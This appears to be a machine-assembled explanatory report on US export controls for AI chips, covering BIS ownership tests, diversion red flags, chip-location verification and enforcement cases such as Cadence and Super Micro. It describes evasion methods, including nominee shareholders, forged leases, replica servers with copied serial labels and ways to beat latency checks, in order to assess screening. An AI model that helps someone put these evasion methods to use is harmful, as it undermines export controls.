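| Ultimate parent test | In force | Yes | Unclear |

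If A were on a restricted-party list but had its headquarters in Germany, the ultimate parent test would no longer apply to H, but the Affiliates Rule, if it were in force, still would. If A were an unlisted company in Shanghai, the ultimate parent test would apply and the Affiliates Rule would not. A seller checking ownership therefore needs two facts about each company at the top of a chain: whether it is on a restricted-party list and where its headquarters are.

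### Whether there was a gap before May 2026

BIS's statement of 31 May 2026 dealt with buyers like H and confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) said that the requirement also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes uncertainty in the trade about whether the requirement had survived BIS's May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before BIS's statement confirming the requirement, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the memo accused the administration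 of leaving Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced AI chips. Citing Bloomberg, Tech Times adds that officials then argued over whether their policy had created a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times says the gap lasted roughly 18 months from the May 2025 announcement, but BIS issued its statement only about a year after that announcement.

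BIS maintains that there was no gap, because it had promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's *new* requirements and the headquarters requirement was older than the rule. This is the better reading of the regulations, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement only for the fastest chips. If that part had lapsed, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a licence for slower chips but not for the fastest ones, which nobody is likely to have intended. Even if there was a gap, it did not extend to China itself, where the earlier licence requirement still applied.

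But sellers may have acted on the other reading. BIS's statement allows genuine data-centre operators to keep using, storing and servicing their chips until further notice. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, this includes operators who may have received chips without a valid licence. BIS would have had little reason to offer this relief if it were sure that no such chips had been delivered. The relief does not extend to sellers' past shipments.

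### What ownership records can show

To apply any of these tests, the reseller has to establish the chain of ownership. It can ask X for a declaration, then check it against company registers, annual reports and commercial databases. This may take a few minutes for an ordinary subsidiary of a large Chinese group, since the group often names the subsidiary in its accounts. The records are much less reliable when the owner wants to stay hidden.

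A shareholder can put its shares in someone else's name. If a Singapore lawyer holds A's 60 percent of H as a nominee, the lawyer is the registered owner but acts on A's instructions. The register names the lawyer instead of A, so the seller would count A's stake as zero. BIS acknowledges in the Federal Register text that listed companies may disguise their stakes. Because the Affiliates Rule imposes strict liability, the seller could still be responsible for an unlicensed sale if A turned out to be the true owner.

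Accurate ownership records can also mislead a screener about who controls a buyer. A might keep 49 percent of H, choose its directors, lend it the money for the servers and be its only customer. The Affiliates Rule covers ownership, not control, so H would fall outside it. BIS treats a large minority stake or a shared board member as a red flag, and it can list H by name if it has evidence of a risk. BIS also invited comments on setting the threshold below 50 percent. A lower threshold would catch more minority holdings, but A could sell more shares and keep control through contracts and loans.

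A newly registered firm may not yet appear in a commercial database, and it has no accounts to read. If the only document available is the firm's own declaration, the seller is relying on the company it is trying to check. BIS gave the creation of new foreign companies as a main reason for the Affiliates Rule, but the rule helps only if the seller or an investigator can find out who owns them.

Company records may not show where a parent company has its headquarters. A register normally lists the registered office, which for many Chinese technology groups is in the Cayman Islands. The licence requirement refers to headquarters, so the seller has to find out where the people who run the group work.

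Ownership can also change between the order and the delivery. If H bought another 15 percent of X in that time, a check made at the time of the order would miss it. Sellers who screen names again before shipment have the same reason to ask again about shareholders.

### Arguments over the 50 percent rule

BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) presented the rule as closing "a significant loophole". The rule restricts a listed company's new subsidiary from the day it is formed, without a separate listing. Kharon observes that unlisted majority-owned subsidiaries are well placed to do business for a listed parent. BIS also argued that many sellers already traced ownership to comply with the Treasury's rule, so a matching threshold would cost them less than a new one.

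The main objection is the amount of work. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that exporters, banks and freight forwarders cannot comply without ownership information that extends to a customer's ultimate owners. Davis Polk concludes that BIS expects companies to collect this information in nearly every transaction. BIS conceded that checking ownership may take longer than searching a list, particularly when the listed owner is a private company.

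BIS's official estimates leave out most of the work of complying with the rule, which would be investigating customers who turn out to have no listed owner and never need a licence application. The agency expected 245 more applications a year, at about half an hour each, and 35 more requests to change a listing, at 15 hours each, for a worldwide total of roughly 645 hours. If a single distributor with 10,000 counterparties spent 15 minutes investigating each, it would need 2,500 hours.

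Small resellers would find this hardest. ArentFox Schiff asks how much research BIS expects when nothing suggests a problem, and what BIS will do with an application if the agency cannot work out the ownership percentages either. The firm hopes BIS will accept an internet search from a small exporter. BIS had not promised that, and a reseller that relied on such a search would be taking a risk because liability is strict.

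Tracing a buyer's owners can cost more than the profit on a sale of ordinary goods, so the objection has some force there. It is weaker for AI servers, because a single rack sells for enough to cover several hours of research and the ultimate parent test already requires sellers to look up the ownership chain.

A second complaint, made by the Chinese experts whom Ma cites, is that Washington uses new restrictions as leverage in trade negotiations. Using the rule this way is also open to objection from the American side. In September 2025, BIS wrote that the older standard did not adequately protect national security, but six weeks later it returned to that standard as part of a trade deal. The concession may have been worth making if it kept rare earths flowing, but it weakens the agency's claim that the rule was necessary. It also makes compliance harder to plan, since a company that bought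 ownership data in October 2025 had lost one of its main reasons for doing so by mid-November. Egan and colleagues still advise companies to use the pause to fill gaps in what they know about their customers' owners.

Suspending the Affiliates Rule has weakened controls on AI chips less than it might seem, because a majority-owned subsidiary of a Chinese company still needs a licence for them under the ultimate parent test, whether or not its parent is listed. The Affiliates Rule would extend the licence requirement to subsidiaries of listed companies based outside the restricted countries, and to buyers such as X, whose listed owners have a majority only when their stakes are added together. It would also cover goods that the chip rules do not. If A's entry covers everything subject to the EAR, H would need a licence for office furniture as well as servers.

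## Checking buyers and shipments that no list names

A Shanghai company can hide behind a nominee shareholder and order servers through a firm whose name, address and registered owners all look harmless. The seller then has to judge the order itself, as BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance already asks sellers to do for goods of every kind. Avellar and Grunewald mention two of the guidance's warning signs: an order that doesn't fit the buyer's needs, and a configuration that doesn't suit the declared location.

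BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven red flags for AI chips and the servers that contain them.

### Eleven red flags for AI chips

The questions in this table come partly from the checks BIS recommends elsewhere in the guidance and partly from the flags themselves. BIS does not pair each flag with a question.

| Red flag | What the seller needs to find out |
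|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | What the company did before, and why it needs the chips now |
| The customer received some before October 2022 and far more afterwards | What new business explains the increase |
| The customer gives a home address and no other site, for more chips than one person would use | Where the chips will run |
| The buyer or the receiving company has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language | Whether a business licence, registry filings and real customers support its account |
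| The installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | The address and the ownership chain, in writing |
| The consignee is a freight forwarder, bank, mail centre or other business with no need for many AI chips | Who takes the goods next, and who will use them |
| The customer's address matches or resembles that of a listed party | Whether the two are separate |
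| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Where the end user actually works |
| The purchaser is in a country for which the chips need a licence | Whether a licence or an exception covers the sale |
| The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | What the building can support, and who says so |
| A customer that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China | Who the users are |

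The controls on AI chips began in October 2022, so the two flags that mention that date fit a middleman who entered the business to evade the controls. They also fit most legitimate buyers, because demand for AI chips soared after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A customer avoids both flags only if it bought such chips before the controls and has not bought many more since. Either flag alone is weak evidence of diversion, but it gives the seller a reason to ask what the chips are for.

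A seller gains no legal protection by not asking such questions. BIS treats an unknown installation address as a red flag, so a seller who doesn't ask for the address already has a duty to inquire. A customer's refusal to answer may also be a red flag. The guidance also repeats the ban on self-blinding. Without that rule, the resellers who asked the fewest questions would have the best legal defence, and diverters would buy from them.

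### What the buyer declares, and whether it is plausible

BIS advises sellers to get a signed end-use statement from a new customer before doing business, particularly outside a group of mostly allied countries. In the statement, the customer gives its line of business, its role in the sale, the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters of its ultimate parent. The customer also says whether it will use the servers, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A customer that plans to resell must name the next buyer. It also promises to follow the EAR and to pass the same terms on to its own customers.

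Anyone planning a diversion can sign the statement, but it is still useful because it commits the buyer to details the seller can check. BIS suggests looking for mismatches, such as a phone number from a different country than the supposed end user's.

Avellar and Grunewald report that exporters' customer checks mostly consist of collecting documents: a name, an address, a date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, they propose that the seller also collect the names of directors, large shareholders and the people who ultimately own the company, and the location of every facility. The seller would then run all of this through software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted parties, though it can find only the links that those filings reveal.

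The seller can also compare the declared use with the buyer's line of business. A biology laboratory that wants an unusually large amount of computing power should be able to explain why. But a diverter can set up or buy a company whose business justifies the order, and a cloud provider is ideal because it could plausibly need almost any number of AI servers. Avellar and Grunewald think local auditors should make this comparison, since business records are hard to obtain in some countries and customers can falsify the copies they supply.

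### An order for 400 servers

Suppose M, a company founded in Manila five months ago, asks a reseller for 400 AI servers. Each holds eight chips, draws 14 kilowatts and costs $400,000, so the order is worth $160 million. M says it will rent computing power to Philippine banks and universities. AI servers do not normally need a licence for export to the Philippines, so the reseller can ship without consulting BIS unless something is wrong with the buyer.

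| Check | What the reseller finds | What would settle any doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses against the lists | No match | No doubt arises |
| Ownership | One shareholder, a Philippine citizen with no known fortune | Proof of where the $160 million comes from |
| Date of incorporation | Five months ago | The founders' work history and signed contracts with customers |
| Line of business | Cloud computing, which fits the order | No doubt arises |
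| Delivery address | A freight forwarder's warehouse | The installation address and a delivery plan |
| Data centre | A lease with one megawatt of power | An electricity contract and confirmation from the building's owner |
| End-use statement | Complete and signed | No doubt arises |

The company's youth and the warehouse address both have innocent explanations, since new cloud companies are common and a forwarder may hold servers until a building is ready. The power supply is much harder to explain. The 400 servers need 5.6 megawatts (400 × 14 kilowatts), not counting cooling, but M's lease provides enough for only about 70 of them.

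BIS recommends asking the data centre for a written statement that M may operate there and that the building can run this type of server. The reseller should find the owner's telephone number independently, because a number on M's letterhead might lead to an accomplice. BIS also describes a visit, or a check by an independent auditor, as good practice. A substation and a cooling plant are much harder to fake than a lease, and a flight to Manila costs very little compared with a $160 million order.

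M might have a contract for six more megawatts that starts in March. If the utility and the building's owner confirm this, the reseller could ship 70 servers now and the rest when the power is available. M should also explain where the money comes from. If an investor is paying, the reseller should screen that investor and trace its ownership, which might lead to Shanghai. If M cannot explain either the power or the money, the reseller should turn down the order or take the facts to BIS.

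BIS advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, because they could give foreign companies access to a lot of computing power. M's order falls well below that threshold. A data centre could hold about 700 servers drawing 14 kilowatts each before reaching it, and a diverter could spread a larger purchase over several sites.

A better-financed diverter would rent a suitable building, install all 400 servers and welcome the reseller's visitors. It could move the servers to Shenzhen a month later.

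### Following the servers after delivery

Avellar and Grunewald think customer checks can screen buyers before export but cannot monitor them afterward. The checks establish who the buyer is at the time of the sale. Once the chips leave the exporter's control, the buyer can resell them, transfer them or build them into a larger cluster, and the file on the buyer will not change. Any later check has to examine the chips or records of their movements.

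The cheapest method is to trace a random sample of chips through the paperwork. An auditor first checks whether the parties, quantities and destinations match across the order, invoice, end-use statement and any licence. The auditor then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's record of what arrived. In M's case, a receipt for 330 servers at an address in Hong Kong would be hard to explain. But diverters can forge these documents too, and the chips become harder to trace after each resale. Avellar and Grunewald think the method is most practical for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

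On a site visit, an inspector compares the serial numbers in the racks with a record of what should be there. But BIS's export filings list cumulative shipments, not a building's current stock, and most owners aren't required to keep inventory logs for BIS. Even without a full record, an inspector would notice if a building was far too small for the servers it supposedly held.

The inspector can usually catch a large diversion by checking a few servers at random. If M had sent half of its 400 servers to Shenzhen, checking five randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal a missing server about 97 percent of the time. If M had sent only 20, checking five would reveal one 23 percent of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 55 for a 95 percent chance. These checks work only if the inspector can recognise a fake. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers put out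 dummy servers with copied serial-number labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and examining labels for tampering. A stronger test is to verify a running chip's identity using the unique cryptographic key inside it.

Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than sending an auditor. The data centre can install fixed cameras, or its staff can carry a camera around while a remote auditor directs them. The main new danger is a convincing AI-generated feed. The auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unscripted, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. The data centre can also point fixed cameras at each other, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another.

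Visits to M's declared building, or video of it, reveal nothing about another building that M has not mentioned. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same problem in Iraq, where it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. The disruption might be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year. However, BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot a swapped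 serial number.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help verify its own location. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its cryptographic key. The landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres away.

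Shenzhen is about 1,100 kilometres from Manila. A server there would take at least 11 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Manila, however good the connection. If M's servers always replied within 5 milliseconds while in Manila, a move to Shenzhen would be obvious.

Real replies take varying amounts of time, because they wait in queues and pass through the server's own software. The landmark has to accept the slowest honest reply, which leaves a cheat some room. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how far away a chip could be while still passing:

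**hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2**

If honest replies take between two and five milliseconds, a chip could be up to 300 kilometres farther away than claimed without its reply time revealing it (200 kilometres per millisecond × 3 milliseconds ÷ 2 for the round trip). If some honest replies take 20 milliseconds, that distance grows to 1,800 kilometres, enough for a chip in Shenzhen with a fast private line to pass for one in Manila.

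When Rajaraman and colleagues simulated an ordinary 5G mobile connection, the variation was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a chip nearly 4,000 kilometres away. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and using a faster class of service, which cut the variation in the simulation to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. However, they simulated only one device on an otherwise idle network. The design would also require new hardware, so it could not help find chips already sold.

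Avellar and Grunewald prefer a version that existing chips could support after a firmware update. They estimate that development would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. A cheat might still use private fibre to speed up replies, or take control of a landmark. The method also cannot find a server in a crate, since a chip has to be running and online to reply. If a diverter sent M's order straight from the warehouse to Shenzhen, BIS or Nvidia would receive no replies, and would notice only if someone was expecting the servers to report.

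Nvidia has built software on this principle. According to TRT World, customers install the program to monitor their chips, and it estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator who controls such a program can also disable or remove it.

Congress may require something stronger. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips. Nvidia had objected in August 2025, when similar proposals were circulating, that "backdoors and kill switches" would be a gift to hackers, according to the Taipei Times (2025). That is a serious objection to a chip that an outsider can shut down, and Rajaraman and colleagues' design comes close to this because their chip stops computing unless it keeps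 passing the location check. But a location check that uses a signed reply to a timing message doesn't require anyone to be able to shut down the chip. Software experts cited in Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) thought Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its chips' security.

### How Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks

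Avellar and Grunewald took candidate measures from nuclear safeguards, banking and earlier proposals for governing AI, and devised some of their own. They kept those that seemed affordable, useful and feasible within about a year, and considered how well each would work against three opponents: a well-funded organisation with links to a state, a company buying through shell companies or middlemen, and a firm set up to broker illegal sales.

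A "high" effectiveness rating means all three would find the check hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" means an opponent with moderate resources could do so alone. Intrusiveness ratings depend on how much access the check requires to premises, internal systems or confidential information.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | High | Invasive |
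| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location by signal delay | High | Not invasive |
| Fixed-camera inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Auditor-directed video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of sellers' customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of the computing power that cloud providers supply | Medium | Relatively invasive |
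| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Not invasive |

The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test any of the methods. Some of the high ratings look generous. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a cheat could manipulate signal delays, and the alleged trick with dummy servers suggests that a careless site visit should be rated medium at most. The ranking is easier to accept than the individual ratings, because all three methods at the top test the chip itself, while both at the bottom depend on documents that a diverter can prepare in advance.

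For the same reason, several paper checks may add less protection than the same number of independent checks. Three independent checks that each caught half of all diverters would together catch seven in eight, but a front company with a forged lease, a plausible website and a cooperative accountant could pass all three paper checks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining different kinds of check, with signal delay as a continuous first test, video when something looks wrong, and site visits for the riskiest exports.

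BIS has too little money to inspect widely, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private auditors to carry out inspections. No such accreditation system exists yet. The auditors could also review whether sellers had checked their customers properly, and a review might be compulsory for any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year. A seller could avoid the review by not reporting such a customer, but BIS could catch some omissions by comparing the reports with shipping records.

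### Criticism of the chipmakers, and their replies

For now, companies largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to check. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, criticises this arrangement. The staff spent 15 months investigating why chips from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments kept turning up in Russian weapons, and called American chipmakers' efforts to comply with export controls "abjectly lacking". Representatives of the four companies testified at a hearing in September 2024 about the flaws in their compliance programmes and how they might improve them.

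The staff also blamed BIS for not requiring chipmakers' compliance programmes to contain specific elements or undergo outside review. They recommended making both compulsory. They also wanted BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when their failure to investigate red flags led to diversion, and to impose larger fines.

The Russian cases are an imperfect guide to AI servers. Many of the chips in weapons are cheap, ordinary parts that pass through many hands, and no manufacturer could visit every buyer, but the seller of a $160 million order could visit that buyer. The staff's point about voluntary programmes applies more directly, since BIS also issued its red flags for AI chips as guidance and presented much of the accompanying advice as suggestions that companies could add to their existing practices.

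Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. In March 2026, days after the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's remarks on smuggling had misled officials, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

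In their letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, the senators argued that Nvidia's duties of due diligence "cannot be waived or outsourced". They wrote that if Nvidia could not stop customers elsewhere from diverting chips bound for Southeast Asia, it was very unlikely to control the use of chips sold directly to China. They were right that Nvidia cannot hand its own duties to a server builder, but the EAR's knowledge standard does not make it responsible for everything its customers' customers do.

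US officials had also found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, according to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026), an October article on the technology site Engadget.

Nvidia has tightened its checks in stages. Under pressure from the Commerce Department, it asked Dell and Super Micro to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information, a technology news outlet, that they had so far escaped detection.

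Nvidia later drew up a list of approved buyers in Asia and removed more than half of its previous customers there, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. Tom's Hardware adds that the company sent inspectors and telephoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine. Nvidia also told its partners to improve their own compliance. This approach reverses the usual burden, because a new company like M would have to earn approval before it could buy. It is unclear from the size of the cut how many of the excluded customers were diverters, and some may have been honest firms without the records to prove it.

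On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

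Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers win approval. He objected instead to BIS's new licence rules, which added another layer of compliance for customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks.

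Making the software compulsory partly answers the objection that customers can switch it off, because Nvidia then has a reason to visit a neocloud whose chips stop reporting. But Nvidia's announcement covers only neoclouds abroad, so a shell company in Texas that bought servers and shipped them to China would not have to install the software.

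## What enforcement cases show that screening caught and missed

Since August 2025, US prosecutors have described real companies similar to the Texas shell company. These companies, in Texas, Florida and California, bought Nvidia chips in America and allegedly sent them to China. Prosecutors have also described a far larger buyer in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors' documents, together with older settlements between BIS and American technology companies, are the best public evidence of how screening works in practice.

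The useful facts in each case are who bought the goods, who was on a restricted-party list at the time, what was stated in the paperwork, what exposed the scheme, how long it ran, and which check could have stopped it. The evidence varies in quality. Cadence and Seagate admitted the conduct described here, and some defendants in the AI-chip cases have pleaded guilty. Most of the rest is allegation, and those defendants are presumed innocent.

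### Listed customers whom the seller knew

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells hardware and software for designing chips. One of its customers was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to the country's Central Military Commission. BIS put NUDT on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that US officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told staff by email that same day that sales to NUDT would now need a licence.

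The sales continued without a license for more than five years. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) through an account under the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which employees knew was an alias. In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the name NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The sales staff earned commissions for meeting quotas, and some hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff.

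A search of the English-language customer file for NUDT would have found nothing, and a search for CSCC would have led to NUDT only if BIS had recorded it as an alias. The address was harder to disguise because Cadence employees installed equipment on NUDT's campus in Changsha. Anyone who compared the installation records with the university's address could have connected CSCC to NUDT.

Cadence cut off CSCC in September 2020 because of CSCC's link to NUDT. Cadence then agreed to let CSCC assign its contracts to Phytium, a chip company that shared personnel with CSCC and was not yet on the Entity List. An internal review led Cadence to put Phytium on hold in March 2021, a month before BIS listed it. A seller relying on the list alone would have kept supplying Phytium until April.

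BIS's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) lists 56 admitted violations involving NUDT, worth about $45.3 million, and two more involving Phytium. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge. After BIS and the Justice Department each credited payments made to the other, Cadence owed more than $140 million in total, about three times the value of the exports to CSCC.

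The hard disk drive maker Seagate sold openly to Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since May 2019. In August 2020, BIS extended the licence requirement to some goods made abroad with American technology. The only two other companies that could make such drives stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue. According to BIS's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), over the next 13 months it supplied about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, in transactions involving listed Huawei companies. It also gave Huawei more than $1 billion in credit to buy more drives.

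Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei, so better name matching would have made no difference. The company needed to determine whether its foreign-made drives were subject to the EAR, which meant examining the equipment in its factories. BIS estimated that the $300 million penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales.

Cadence and Seagate both failed at the last factor in the formula for the share of diverters stopped, which is acting on a hit. GlobalFoundries failed at the factor before it, because a data-entry error kept a listed buyer's name out of the screened fields. Better data or software could have fixed only GlobalFoundries' failure.

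After BIS extended the rule, two of the world's three suppliers stopped selling without having been investigated or fined. Penalty records cover only the third, Seagate, but its two competitors matter as much to this question.

### Blacklisted universities and their local suppliers

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000, and published the procurement record on its website. The Reuters investigation *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) found this purchase among 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from that year.

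The records also show that Beihang University, another university with close ties to the defence industry, bought four A800 chips in April, and that Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September. According to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), CNN separately found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them within the previous few months.

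Any seller who searched the list for Northwestern Polytechnical would have found it. But the university bought from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a Chinese supplier with little reason to screen a Chinese customer against an American list. The EAR cover such transfers, but BIS has little practical means of enforcing the regulations within China. Firms earlier in the supply chain may never have seen the university's name.

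The records contain little about where the chips came from, so they don't show which earlier sale went wrong. A smuggler may have brought the H200s into China, or they may have entered under a licence and then passed to a buyer it did not cover. BIS had been approving some H200 exports case by case since January.

The outright chip purchases that Baptista describes add up to only 20 chips, or two and a half standard servers, even including those by institutions without known military ties. They are better evidence that blacklisted buyers can get chips on a retail market than of how much computing power the Chinese military has obtained.

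### Front companies inside the United States

The Entity List names only foreign parties, so a U.S. company cannot normally appear on it. Selling chips to a U.S. company is an ordinary domestic sale unless the seller knows they are going abroad. If the buyer then ships the chips overseas, it becomes the exporter, so the company diverting the chips fills in the export papers and is responsible for screening the foreign customer.

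In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company that began business shortly after BIS introduced the chip controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* values the alleged exports between October 2022 and July 2025 at tens of millions of dollars. At least 21 of ALX's shipments went to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

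ALX received payment from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, but none from those recipients. Investigators worked this out from export records, business records and company websites. They then searched ALX's office and seized phones that, according to the department, contained messages about shipping chips to China through Malaysia.

ALX's supplier could have asked why a new company wanted these chips and who would use them. A bank could have noticed that the payer and the recipient were different companies in different countries. But few firms in the chain would have seen both warning signs. The supplier knew about the order, the forwarder about the delivery, and the bank about the payment. Investigators could put all three together.

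The Texas case, which officials called Operation Gatekeeper, involved Hao Global, a company in Missouri City. Dennis (2026) reports in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that the company bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad labelled "adapter modules" and "computer servers". When the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, it said Hao Global and its owner had already pleaded guilty. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and had received more than $50 million from China.

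The local US attorney described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". Hao Global's chips were worth as much as the hypothetical order from M in Manila, and it would have had the same trouble explaining where it would get the money and electricity. A supplier who asked might have stopped the sale, though a buyer posing as a reseller could answer that its customers would arrange the electricity.

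Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, had an even less plausible cover. According to Dennis, it dealt in Nvidia chips instead of property. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names four people charged with conspiring to export the chips. Prosecutors allege that 400 A100s went to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. Comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business is a weak check on a careful diverter, but it would have flagged an order for 400 AI chips from an apparent real estate company.

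The orders placed by Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, suited its line of business much better. Its owner was arrested on 1 October 2026 after an indictment over more than $300 million worth of servers. According to Rajaraman and colleagues' summary of the charges, the servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false end-user paperwork. Some contained A100s or H100s, and others contained RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* also reports the arrest.

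Earthmade dealt in servers, so a supplier who checked its website, history and line of business might have found nothing odd. To test the story, the supplier would have had to confirm that the declared end users existed, had ordered the servers and had somewhere to run them.

### A pass-through buyer with help inside the seller

The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker whose compliance staff had become suspicious. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies their alleged buyer only as Company-1, a firm in Southeast Asia.

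Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to prosecutors, false documents presented it as the end user while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Nothing in the charges suggests that Company-1 was on a restricted-party list, and if it was not, a search for its name would have found no match.

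Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang then worked to lift the holds, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

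The defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit in August 2025, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

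Checking the power supply may have been a simpler test. At the price and power draw of the servers in the Manila example, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, which would need almost 88 megawatts before cooling. A forged lease would have been unlikely to satisfy an auditor who asked the utility about Company-1's power supply. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would also have exposed the replicas.

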